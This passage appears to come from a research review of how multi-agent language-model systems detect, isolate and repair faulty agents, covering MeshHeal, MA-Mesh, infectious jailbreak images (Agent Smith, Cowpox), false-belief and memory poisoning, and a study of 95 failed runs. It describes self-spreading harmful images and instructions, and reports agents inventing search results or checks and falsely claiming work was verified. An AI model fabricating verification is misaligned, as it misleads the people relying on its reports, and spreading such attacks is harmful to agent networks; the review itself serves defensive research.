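In a similar failure in China on 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the roads of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a communication or software fault triggered the cars' safe-stop procedure, though investigators had not yet confirmed the cause. Some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, and China suspended new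 robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

If cars stopped independently, a large fleet would nearly always have a few stationary cars and almost never a hundred at once. But a power cut or a fault in shared software can make many stop together. Even if stopping is the safest choice for each car, together they can block a city's ambulances. The fleet as a whole therefore needs a safe state, with a limit on how many cars can stop in the road at once and a way to clear them. Waymo came closer to this when it eventually told its cars to park out of the way and return to the depots in waves, instead of leaving each one to wait at its junction.

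### The European rule on safe halting

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that, where appropriate, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so the developer has to work out what that is for each system. Under Article 15, developers may also use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust.

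These articles do not apply directly to most road vehicles, which have their own EU approval rules. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The Act's rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

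## Agent networks that isolate, replace and readmit faulty members

A faulty agent can be hard to notice because it still replies to messages in the right format, even though the quality of its work has dropped and stays low. Cloud engineers call this kind of fault a gray failure, and Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the term to networks of agents in *MeshHeal*. The cause may be an overfull context, an out-of-date memory, a broken tool or a provider's change to the underlying model.

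Ordinary health checks test whether a program is running. In a heartbeat check, for instance, one program regularly asks another for a reply and treats silence as a failure. An agent with a gray failure passes because it replies on time, and the fault shows only in the content of its work. A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a gray failure, since healthy agents make mistakes too. A network therefore has to keep bad work out of the current task while it gathers evidence over many tasks about whether the agent has become less reliable.

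### How MeshHeal reviews each piece of work

MeshHeal has no central controller. Each agent communicates only with its neighbours and has a list of abilities, such as handling equations or reading diagrams. In the tests, every task needed two abilities, and no single agent had both. A task starts at a random agent, which does any part it can and passes the rest towards the nearest agent with an ability the task still needs. In one task, the agents had to count the musical instruments in a list that also included a carrot and a cauliflower. One agent picked out the instruments, and another added them up.

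Before the network uses a piece of work, a neighbour with the same ability reviews it. The reviewer scores the work between 0 and 1 in three separate calls, and MeshHeal takes the median. A committee of two reviewers then takes over in any of these cases:

- The median is 0.40 or lower.
- The standard deviation of the three scores is at least 0.55.
- The worker is already under suspicion, or the task is a test of an isolated agent.

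The two committee members score the work separately, read each other's explanations and score it again. The average of their second scores is the final score. If it is 0.40 or lower, each member writes a correction, and one member combines the two corrections into a replacement, which nobody reviews. The low score stays on the original worker's record.

The committee is called in only when the scores disagree extremely. Three scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.58, and even scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would not differ enough to involve the committee.

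In one task, a degraded agent had to identify a shape from its coordinates. It confidently described a hexagon, although the path had only three distinct points. One committee member scored the answer 0 and the other scored it 0.5. After reading each other's reasons, both scored it 0, and the replacement correctly described a triangle.

Chen and colleagues measured how often replacement helped when the work was a final answer. It corrected 15 of 32 wrong answers and made one of 32 right answers wrong, a better ratio than most models achieve when they revise their own answers without feedback. With two degraded agents, accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, was 90.0%. It fell to 86.5% when a single reviewer did the committee's job and to 84.4% when the network left rejected work in place.

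### From normal to isolated and back

The scores also feed a slower loop that decides how much work an agent should get. For each type of task and each ability, MeshHeal subtracts the agent's score from the recent average of its healthy neighbours. It averages the last eight of these shortfalls to get x̄, then calculates

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

Here m is the median of the healthy neighbours' average shortfalls, and p is their 25th percentile. The result, z, is large when an agent does worse than its neighbours by more than healthy agents usually differ from one another.

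Suppose the neighbours average 0.90 and the agent averages 0.65, a shortfall of 0.25. If m is 0 and p is −0.05, the divisor takes its minimum value of 0.10 and z is 2.5. If healthy agents vary more and p is −0.20, the divisor is 0.20 and z is 1.25. Work that scores 0.65 passes the first review, so only the slow loop can detect this kind of decline.

| Change of state | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
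| Normal to watched | z is at least 1.2 | The agent keeps its work, but a committee reviews all of it |
| Normal or watched to isolated | z is at least 2.0 twice in a row | The agent gets no ordinary work but still passes messages on |
| Isolated to watched | z falls below 2.0 | The agent gets ordinary work again, under committee review |
| Watched to normal | z falls below 1.2 | The extra reviews end |

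MeshHeal changes an agent's state only when it has at least three comparable scores. An isolated agent would otherwise have no chance to show that it had recovered, so after ten tasks it becomes eligible for a probe. The next suitable task that reaches one of its neighbours goes to the isolated agent, and a committee reviews the result.

In a test on 630 maths problems, the researchers switched one agent, A5, from GPT-OSS-120B to the far weaker Llama-3.2-1B at task 127. The network put A5 under watch at task 129 and isolated it at task 132. The researchers restored the original model at task 379, but A5 did not return to watched status until task 422 or to normal status until task 430. Recovery took 51 tasks because probes were at least ten tasks apart and A5's average still included old scores.

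Chen and colleagues use three measures of self-healing. Detection delay is the number of tasks between an agent's decline and its isolation. Over five runs, it averaged 8.0 for A5 and 12.4 for a second agent, A3, with a maximum of 22. Closure, which they adapt from self-stabilizing systems, requires a detected agent to stay isolated, except for probes, until it recovers. Both agents did so in all five runs. Reintegration delay is the number of tasks between recovery and normal work, and it averaged 46 for A5 and 45 for A3. None of the five systems they compared with MeshHeal fully isolated a degraded agent.

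A slow return does little harm while other agents have the same ability, but it would leave a healthy agent idle when the network is short of that ability. The network could also readmit an agent too early. Each type of task has its own z, but the agent has only one state, so an agent that had recovered at geometry but not at algebra could return to normal because of its geometry. The tests didn't cover this case, because the researchers degraded and restored all of an agent's abilities together.

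### Accuracy, cost and scale

The main test used the BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro benchmarks. The six-agent network ran first with every agent healthy and then with agents A3 and A5 degraded.

| System | Accuracy, all healthy | Accuracy, two degraded | Tokens per task, two degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
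| RAPS | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

Symphony runs three plans in parallel and takes a vote. In SAC, three teams refine their answers over two rounds before a majority vote. Both spend the extra computation on every task, whether or not an agent's performance has declined. RAPS and AgentNet send work to agents with better records, but cannot repair an answer already in progress. AutoGen used agent A3 as a manager that handled every task, so degrading A3 harmed every task.

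The evidence that MeshHeal uses fewer tokens than Symphony is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. In the test where A5 and A3 declined and recovered at different times, MeshHeal's accuracy after the first decline was 81.2% and Symphony's was 80.6%. With Llama-3.3-70B as the healthy model, Symphony was slightly more accurate, at 78.6% to MeshHeal's 78.2%. MeshHeal used about half as many tokens as Symphony in both tests.

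Comparing agents with their neighbours also matters. With one of the two pairs of models tested, a simpler detector with a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents as well as the two degraded ones. MeshHeal's detector isolated only the two degraded agents with both pairs. But the researchers simulated decline by substituting a much weaker model. In an audit of the default pair, reviewers gave healthy agents' work an average score of 0.89 and degraded agents' work 0.08. An agent that had lost only part of its context would probably be harder to detect.

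The team also built networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents and degraded a third of the agents in each. MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent, including all 192 in the largest network. Accuracy in that network was 80.8% when every agent could reach every other directly and 81.4% when each had about five neighbours. In a 288-agent network, one agent listed the possible sizes of a school and needed another to add them up. MeshHeal had isolated the nearest agent with that ability, so the task passed through two others to a healthy one three steps away.

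These sparse networks suited the method because the researchers made sure that every working agent had a healthy neighbour with the same ability, and that a healthy agent with each required ability was at most three steps away. A real network might not meet either condition.

### Why abilities assigned by prompt hide routing errors

Many researchers test agent networks by running the same model behind every agent and assigning abilities in the prompt. One agent's instructions might describe it as good at geometry and warn that it is unreliable at algebra. Chen and colleagues found that such instructions barely restrict what a model can do. Across five models, the warning widened the accuracy gap between assigned and unassigned abilities by only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered 83.1% of questions outside its assigned abilities and 83.3% of questions within them.

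If all the agents in a network run the same capable model, a geometry agent that receives an algebra problem will probably solve it, and the final score won't reveal the routing error. To expose such errors, the researchers gave each healthy agent a strong model for its listed abilities and a weak one for everything else. Routing errors probably do more harm in this setup than in a real network whose agents share one capable model, so good routing would improve results less there.

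### Replacing an agent within the task

MeshHeal keeps a place for a faulty agent until it recovers, whereas *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) replaces the agent during the task. Each agent in MA-Mesh has a proxy, a program through which all its messages pass. Before work begins, a language model writes a plan that gives each agent a role and specifies which other agents' work it should evaluate and by what criteria. A tester, for example, might check whether a programmer's code meets the requirements.

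If an agent's work falls short, the agent gets feedback and tries again. After too many failed attempts, or if the agent doesn't respond in time, a separate meta-agent creates a new agent with a refined description of the same role. The old agent does not return, and the team continues without replanning the whole task.

The main comparison was with a method from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The method adds a challenger, which is an instruction telling every agent to question the messages it receives, and an inspector, which is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. Lee and colleagues ran both methods with GPT-4.1 mini on four benchmarks: two for software development, GAIA, and a set of expert-level science questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the four.

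| Fault | MA-Mesh | Challenger and inspector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 52.1% |
| Some agents shut down | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Words in prompts replaced, deleted or shuffled | 51.8% | 26.2% |
| The same changes to agents' outputs | 53.0% | 32.7% |
| All three | 50.3% | 5.4% |

A challenger or inspector can correct a message but cannot replace an agent that has stopped, which explains the result for agents that shut down. Damaged outputs are a fairer test because both methods address them, and MA-Mesh still led by 20 points. Replacement also suits damaged prompts because the new agent gets new instructions. It helps less when the fault lies outside the agent, as with unreliable tools, where MA-Mesh's lead was under five points.

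MA-Mesh needs both peer evaluation and replacement. On web development with all three faults, its accuracy fell from 49.8% to 17.6% without peer evaluation, 4.1% without replacement and zero without either. In the cost comparison, its model calls cost $0.17 and it took 4.5 minutes, while the challenger and inspector cost $0.20 and took 8.3 minutes.

### A central controller with a repair budget

MeshHeal and MA-Mesh check whether an agent is doing good work. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) instead describes an orchestrator that identifies what kind of fault has occurred. This central program runs an agent's steps, watches for signs of trouble and matches each kind of failure to a repair.

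| Failure | First repairs to try |
|---|---|
| A tool doesn't respond | Wait and retry, or use an equivalent tool |
| A tool rejects the agent's request | Correct the request |
| Retrieved information is out of date | Retrieve it again |
| Two sources disagree | Check an independent source |
| The agent repeats itself without progress | Stop the loop and replan from a stable checkpoint |

The orchestrator prefers small repairs to a completely new plan. A verifier then checks the result, and a rejection counts as a new failure. Each repair, even a failed one, draws on a budget with separate limits for retries, new plans, substitute tools, time and cost. When the budget runs out, the orchestrator gives a reduced answer, asks for help or stops.

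The main test used 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and injected faults. The orchestrator completed 98.8% of the runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retrying, 93.8% for replanning from scratch and 70.1% with no recovery. Choosing the right repair mattered most when few attempts were allowed. With one repair attempt, the orchestrator succeeded 94.0% of the time and simple retrying 85.3%. With five, the rates were 100% and 99.2%.

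In a separate test, tools returned plausible but wrong results without any error message. The orchestrator passed on a wrong answer in 17.6% of cases without its verifier and in none with it.

The repair table had an entry for each of the seven kinds of fault in the main test, so the result does not show how the orchestrator would handle a fault its designers had not foreseen. Older self-healing software had the same limitation. A small test with a live model added little evidence, because the orchestrator, simple retrying and replanning all completed every task.

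### Measuring recovery time

MeshHeal's delays are counts of tasks. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) proposes a measure in seconds, the mean time to recovery for agentic systems, and divides each recovery into three parts:

T = T_detect + T_decide + T_execute

In 200 simulated runs, most of the recovery time went on carrying out the repair and very little on choosing it, so a system would save more time by speeding up the repair itself. The median recovery took 4.5 seconds when the system retried a tool, 7.0 seconds when it rolled back and 12.2 seconds when it asked a person to approve. The delays were simulated, so these figures don't measure how quickly a real person would respond.

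For a gray failure, the time before detection may matter most. The formal definition measures time from when the system detects the fault, although the breakdown includes detection time. Measuring from detection would miss the tasks A5 worked on between its decline and its isolation. MeshHeal's detection delay includes those tasks, but the researchers could measure it only because they knew when they had switched the model.

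The paper also connects recovery time to the share of time a system works normally:

uptime = time between faults / (time between faults + recovery time)

Halving the recovery time therefore raises uptime as much as doubling the time between faults. By the formula above, the paper's figures of 6.73 seconds between faults and 6.21 seconds to recover give an uptime of only 52%, with the other 48% of the time spent on repair. The paper reports that the system spent about 8% of its time on corrections. That figure appears to come from a simpler calculation, 1 − 6.21/6.73, which gives a lower limit on uptime, as Or proves, rather than the share of time spent on repair.

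### Does the shape of the team matter?

A team's structure determines whether any agent can notice or replace a faulty contribution. Huang and colleagues compared three structures by making one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. In a linear team, each agent passes work to the next. In a flat team, agents discuss the work as equals. In a hierarchical team, one agent at the top receives contributions from the others, which may also talk to each other.

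Hierarchical teams lost the least performance, at 5.5%, compared with 10.5% for flat teams and 23.7% for linear ones. The researchers think this is because the agent at the top receives several versions of the same answer, so it can pass over a bad one. Adding the challenger and the inspector together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two weaker structures. These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models.

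Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In more than 29,000 runs, they delayed, dropped or damaged messages between agents. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, chains in 3.3% and hierarchies in 3.2%.

The names are misleading, however, because the "flat" team in this study was just the chain with one extra connection, which sent the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. The hierarchy had one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor had no other version to compare. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence on its way from the worker, and only the flat team had a second route for it. When the evidence was lost in transit, the flat team's success rate was about 66 points higher than the others'. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced the evidence,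 the difference was under one point.

The two studies therefore agree more than one would expect from their headline figures. In each, the most resilient team was the one whose deciding agent had a second source for what it needed. That source can also be a later step. In website-administration tasks, chains and hierarchies sometimes lost a tool's result but went back to the site afterwards. Of 110 such runs with one model, 82 obtained a later table of results, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

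On a shared set of runs, adding the spare route rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, while switching to a better model rescued at most 4.5%. For a lost message, the simplest repair may be to send it again. In a smaller experiment, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from zero to 100% for lost and duplicated messages, but did little for messages that arrived incomplete or wrong.

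### When the reviewers are wrong

Reviewers often fail to notice missing information. In one run by Zhou and colleagues, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer happened to be correct, but the run counted as a failure because the answer was unsupported. Of the failures caused by incomplete messages like this one, 76.2% gave no immediate warning. The spare route barely reduced these silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs with the chain and 16.6% with the flat team.

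Adding reviewers does not solve this if they make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. But if the second misses 90% of the errors that the first missed, 9% get through. This is a realistic concern because models in Tsui's self-correction tests caught few of the mistakes they had already missed once. In MeshHeal's main test, every healthy reviewer ran the same model as the healthy workers. If only one suitable neighbour is available, MeshHeal calls it twice to form a committee.

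Lee and colleagues found that changing only the proxies' model from GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini 3 Flash raised accuracy with damaged outputs from 67.9% to 85.8% on one of the software benchmarks. This suggests that a different reviewer can help, but the new model was also more capable, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Reviewers can also be faulty, so Chen and colleagues degraded A3 and A5 as reviewers as well as workers. MeshHeal bars watched and isolated agents from reviewing, but a degraded agent can keep reviewing until the network detects it. An overly generous reviewer is more dangerous than an overly harsh one, because a high score ends the review, while a low score brings in the committee, which limits the damage. The slow loop scores only the work an agent produces, so an agent that worked well but reviewed badly could keep reviewing indefinitely.

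Comparison with neighbours fails if most of them decline together. If a provider's update lowered every agent's scores from 0.9 to 0.6, no agent would score below the others, and z would stay near zero. The tests did not cover this situation, because every ability still had two healthy agents out of three after A3 and A5 declined. MA-Mesh has a similar gap, because Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail.

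Even a reviewer with the right information may not use it. Of the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

When a reviewer rejects something, the repair still needs a source that the fault has not reached. Zhou and colleagues tested this by corrupting evidence and letting the team check it and request it again. The chain recovered in all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, but in none when later deliveries were also corrupt. In that second case, the flat team still succeeded in all 18 runs by using its spare route, but it failed in every run when the fault reached that route too.

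## Repair that spreads from agent to agent

Agents that exchange messages, files or memories can pass on errors along with their work. Peer review can isolate a few faulty agents, but it may be too slow if each faulty agent is already corrupting others. Some researchers have therefore tried sending repairs through the same channels that spread the errors.

### How one image spread through a population

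Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated large populations of agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that handles text and images. Each agent kept its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album, replacing the oldest one.

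The researchers then planted a harmful image that agents tended to choose over other images and that made them produce harmful text. When they planted it in one of 256 agents, about 98% of the agents were producing the text by round 24. In a run with a million agents, they planted it in 1,024 to save computing time, and it reached almost all the others within 27 to 31 rounds.

If i is the share of agents carrying the image, it changes at the rate

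di/dt = βi(1 − i)/2 − γi

Here β is the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the image to a partner that lacks it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The first term is halved because there are half as many conversations as agents and the image travels only from asker to answerer. The infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β if β is greater than 2γ, and falls to zero otherwise.

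Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents carry the image and β is 0.8. If γ is 0.1, about 36 agents catch it in the next round and 10 lose it. The infection grows until 750 agents carry the image. After that, 75 agents catch it and 75 lose it each round, so the total stays the same. If γ is 0.5, about 36 agents catch it in the next round and 50 lose it, and the infection eventually dies out.

The image takes little longer to spread through a larger population. If every carrier passes it on and none recovers, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. Smaller albums limited the harm somewhat because they dropped the image sooner. In one setting, cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the share of agents producing harmful text at round 16 from 78% to 54%. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that keeps β at or below 2γ.

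### Cowpox

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence for an operator who controls only a few of the agents. The operator uses these as recovery agents, which chat like the others but have their answers checked for harmful content by a language model. When the model flags an answer, the recovery agent replaces the image that led to it with a harmless, corrective one. Agents whose recent chats contain the harmful text are slightly more likely to choose the corrective image than the harmful one.

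An infected agent that receives the corrective image starts passing it on instead of the harmful one. In one simulation, an agent playing a mouse called Mary caught the harmful image in round 3 and spread it in round 4. The agent received the corrective image from another agent in round 25 and passed it on in round 26. An uninfected agent that stores the corrective image is protected until the image drops out of its album.

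This adds a third group to the equation, the share c of agents that are spreading the correction. In each round, the two shares change by

Δi = ½[βi(1 − i − c) − (ε − η)ic]

Δc = ½[δc(1 − i − c) + (ε − η)ic]

Each new symbol is the chance that an asker changes its partner's condition. A corrected agent converts an unaffected one with chance δ and an infected one with chance ε, while an infected agent converts a corrected one back with chance η. In the earlier equation each carrier recovered at a fixed rate, but here recovery speeds up as the correction spreads.

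Wu and colleagues proved that if ε is greater than η, the infected share eventually falls to zero. The proof assumes a large population, agents that never forget either image, and at least one agent that already has the correction. The condition does not involve β, so the infection eventually dies out however fast the harmful image spreads at first, but a fast start still does damage. For example, in a population of 1,000 agents with β = 0.8, δ = ε = 0.6 and η = 0.2, suppose 500 are infected and 100 corrected. The next round brings 80 new infections, while a net 10 agents move from infected to corrected, so the infection is still growing. With 500 infected and 450 corrected, there are 10 new infections and a net 45 agents move to corrected, so the infection shrinks.

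The main tests used 128 agents, including four recovery agents (about 3%). Without recovery agents, the infected share peaked at 99% to 100% and was still at least 94% in round 50. With them, it peaked at 55% to 78% and fell to 3% or less by round 50. But 84% to 92% of agents had still produced harmful text at least once by round 32. Using 16 recovery agents lowered the peak to about 40%.

A single check by the detector missed harmful content in 12.5% of test cases and raised a false alarm in 2.8%. Wu and colleagues argue that misses matter little because a recovery agent usually encounters the harmful image several times.

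### Suppressing the image or removing it

The proof ends with every agent spreading the correction, so the population does not return to its original state. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, tested Cowpox with four agents infected at the start and found that agents kept choosing the same few images. On the main model, the variety of images chosen over 64 rounds was 41% to 60% of normal. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that their method could make conversations monotonous and cannot fully restore lost information.

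Ma and colleagues propose instead that each agent clean its own album. The agent simulates conversations between several invented characters, and if they all keep choosing the same image and giving similar replies, it concludes that it is infected. If its replies changed suddenly, it removes the latest image and exchange, which is a short rollback. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the album and tests each part until it has narrowed down where the harmful image is.

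With this method, at most 5.5% of agents became infected in the main tests, and the variety of images stayed normal on the main model. In a separate test, it removed 97.7% of harmful images and kept 80.6% of harmless ones. However, it took about twice as long to run, and every agent has to use it, whereas Cowpox needs only a few recovery agents. The comparison comes from the team that designed the rival method.

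### Does this carry over to language-model teams?

Agent Smith and Cowpox used small, old models, random pairings and albums that regularly discarded their contents. Wu and colleagues say both the attack and the defence would have to change for systems that work differently. Teams of language-model agents usually exchange text, which they reword as they pass it on, and they may keep files indefinitely.

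*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of six coding agents that shared files and could message each other. One agent started with instructions to spread an idea. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more readily than harmful ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In longer chains, where agents lost their context between meetings and kept only their files, rewording often diluted the idea. The researchers found attempts to spread ideas this way on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but no evidence of great success. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

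Harmful instructions spread more widely in the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026). They passed between assistants through documents that the assistants' users exchanged, in chains of up to eight hops, and reached 60% to 80% of assistants in the larger tests.

It is harder to say how often such agents recover. *AgentWorm* (2026) applies a similar equation to text agents and projects that about 95% would stay infected even with the most resistant model tested, but it assumes a recovery rate of 5% per cycle. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did harm in 40% to 95% of cases when they took over an unsafe task in progress, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The study tested single handovers, so the results do not show that an outbreak would sustain itself.

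The best evidence on recovery comes from *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One agent promoted a false claim to five others, which had private memories and could search and publish on a simulated web. When asked on their own, the ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds together, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.9% and GPT-5.5 averaged 50.4%.

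In a test with two smaller models, the researchers withdrew the promoter halfway through. Acceptance then changed by less than one percentage point in five rounds. In the terms of the earlier equation, γ was close to zero, probably because the articles and memories remained. The researchers also compared four ways of reducing acceptance:

| Measure | Agents accepting the claim | Claims accepted by all five |
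|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Labels on official sources | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| A reminder to think independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| A correction sent to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The first two measures were in place from the start, and the corrections began in round 6, after the promoter had left. Refuting articles competed with the old ones in search results, while the direct correction reached every agent. More than a quarter of agents still accepted the claim.

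### Cleaning a shared memory

Removing false content from memory requires finding it, and a filter that checks for suspicious wording may miss it. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a toxicity filter passed every summary of a hostile conversation as clean. Replies from agents that read those summaries still averaged a toxicity score of 0.141, compared with 0.001 for agents that read neutral ones.

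*memorywire* (2026) describes a test that plants 30 false or harmful entries in a memory store and scores the clean-up as

score = H(share of bad entries removed, share of good entries kept) × resistance to their return

where H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. Content filters scored only 0.036. Rollback and records of where each entry came from worked much better, although the same developers made both the test and the record-keeping tool. In *MemSecBench* (2026), the main difficulty in selective repair was keeping the harmless memories.

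Deleting a false entry may leave the errors it caused in place. In one case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent had to name a new button on a web page. The wrong name was in its stored evidence, an observation based on that evidence, and its saved answer. Methods that only deleted the false memories did not recover the right answer. The successful repair replaced all three entries and reran the steps that depended on them.

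*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that in a system with several agents, a correction may reach one agent while a second keeps a rule it derived from the error. The agent that sent the original information may have no authority to change the second agent's memory.

### When the correction is wrong

A channel that spreads corrections can also spread false ones. Cowpox rarely raises false alarms, but each one can create an image designed to spread. An attacker can also use the corrective image to make a new harmful one. Wu and colleagues tested this by releasing such an image in round 65. It caused a second wave with a much lower peak than the first. They argue that the defender has an advantage because a harmful image must both attract agents and make them misbehave, while a corrective image only has to attract them.

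That advantage is specific to this kind of attack. Spreading a false statement is no more difficult than spreading a true one, and agents may be unable to tell them apart. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that falsehoods could enter shared memory whether the system relied on agreement between sources, consistency or source authority. Yu and colleagues tested a direct correction that was true, but a false one sent through the same trusted channel might displace a true belief just as well.

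Papadopoulos and colleagues tested pairs of agents, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to some agents' instructions. The warning almost completely stopped the spread, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded an infected one to remove the idea from its own files. But in separate tests on coding teams, infected agents talked about "purging" clean ones. One declared another agent hostile and called for help to lock down the code. An agent receiving such a message could mistake it for a legitimate attempt at repair.

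A general warning is safer to spread than a replacement belief, because each agent can still check its own memory before changing anything. A false warning would waste effort and might make agents distrust good information, but it would not overwrite that information directly. When a correction replaces stored content, a record of every agent that received it would make it easier to withdraw if it turned out to be wrong. Those agents would also have to undo any conclusions they had drawn from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no method for rolling back shared memory across several agents.

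## Ninety-five failed runs and what recovery would have reached

Many of the tests described so far used faults that researchers had introduced. Wang and colleagues instead studied 95 runs in which teams of agents failed without introduced faults. For each run, they traced where the error began and judged which kinds of repair could have addressed it.

### The runs and the record of each failure

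Wang and colleagues completed 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts at questions that require web searches and other tools. They completed another seven from the runs published with MAST, a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. Of the 184 Who&When runs, 58 used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. In the other 126, a manager assembled a group of specialist agents for each question. People had labelled each Who&When run with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, whose correction would have made the run succeed.

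Their record for each run starts with the earliest fault that led to the failure. It then traces the wrong state until the failure became visible, noting any evidence against the error and any attempt to repair it. In one MAST run they use as an example, a team had to fix a slider that blocked other controls in the plotting library Matplotlib. One agent wrote a test that opened a window and needed somebody to operate it by hand. Nobody did, so the test's only output was a message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem was solved, adding that "The above output is just an example". The planner replied that the solution had been tested, and it ended the task. The record lists the agent's report as the start of the error and the remark about the example as evidence that the planner ignored.

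MAST's labels describe how a failure looks, which may be of little help in repairing it. The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 of the 95 runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision and 16 with an invented fact, while the rest began with a corrupted handoff, a misread result or a faulty brief.

A language model, Claude, read each run in full and filled in the record's 38 fields. No person repeated the work, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. The nearest substitute is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When. The origin Claude chose was within one step of the labeled decisive step in 52 of 88 runs. This is only modest support, because half of the runs by the manager-led teams had nine steps or fewer, and a random guess in a nine-step run would be that close up to a third of the time.

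The human labels are also uncertain. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of them and found 14 doubtful. In nine of the 14, the team of agents had tried several plans, each of which could have its own decisive mistake. In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 picked the labelled step 53% of the time when the label was sound and 7% of the time when it was doubtful, so doubtful labels partly explain its low overall score.

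### Where the errors entered

In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible much later. Across all 95 runs, the most common error was a wrong decision made with adequate information, which occurred in 40 runs. In another 25, an agent invented something, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out.

In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the error began before the step that people had labelled as decisive. Usually the plan or the team's list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the labelled step was based on it. Rolling back to just before that step would have kept the assumption.

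Wang and colleagues also found an unexpected fault in the harness. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web surfer, for 21 of those 25 failures. This result comes from a text search of all 184 runs, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement.

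### Evidence that nobody used

Most of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it.

| What happened | Runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| The run contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 (7%) |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem | 29 (31%) |
| A retry, a new plan or another response followed | 34 (36%) |
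| The response removed part of the wrong state | 4 (4%) |
| The response removed all of it | 0 |

In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

The zero in the last row is partly a result of how the researchers chose the runs. Every run had failed, and the record covers only errors that contributed to the failure, so it leaves out any error that the agents fully repaired. The agents did make such repairs. In 11 runs, the human label was on an earlier step than the one in Claude's record, and in most of these the labelled step was a real error that the agents later corrected, before a different error caused the failure. The table therefore cannot give a success rate for repair, but the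 runs do show how repairs fail.

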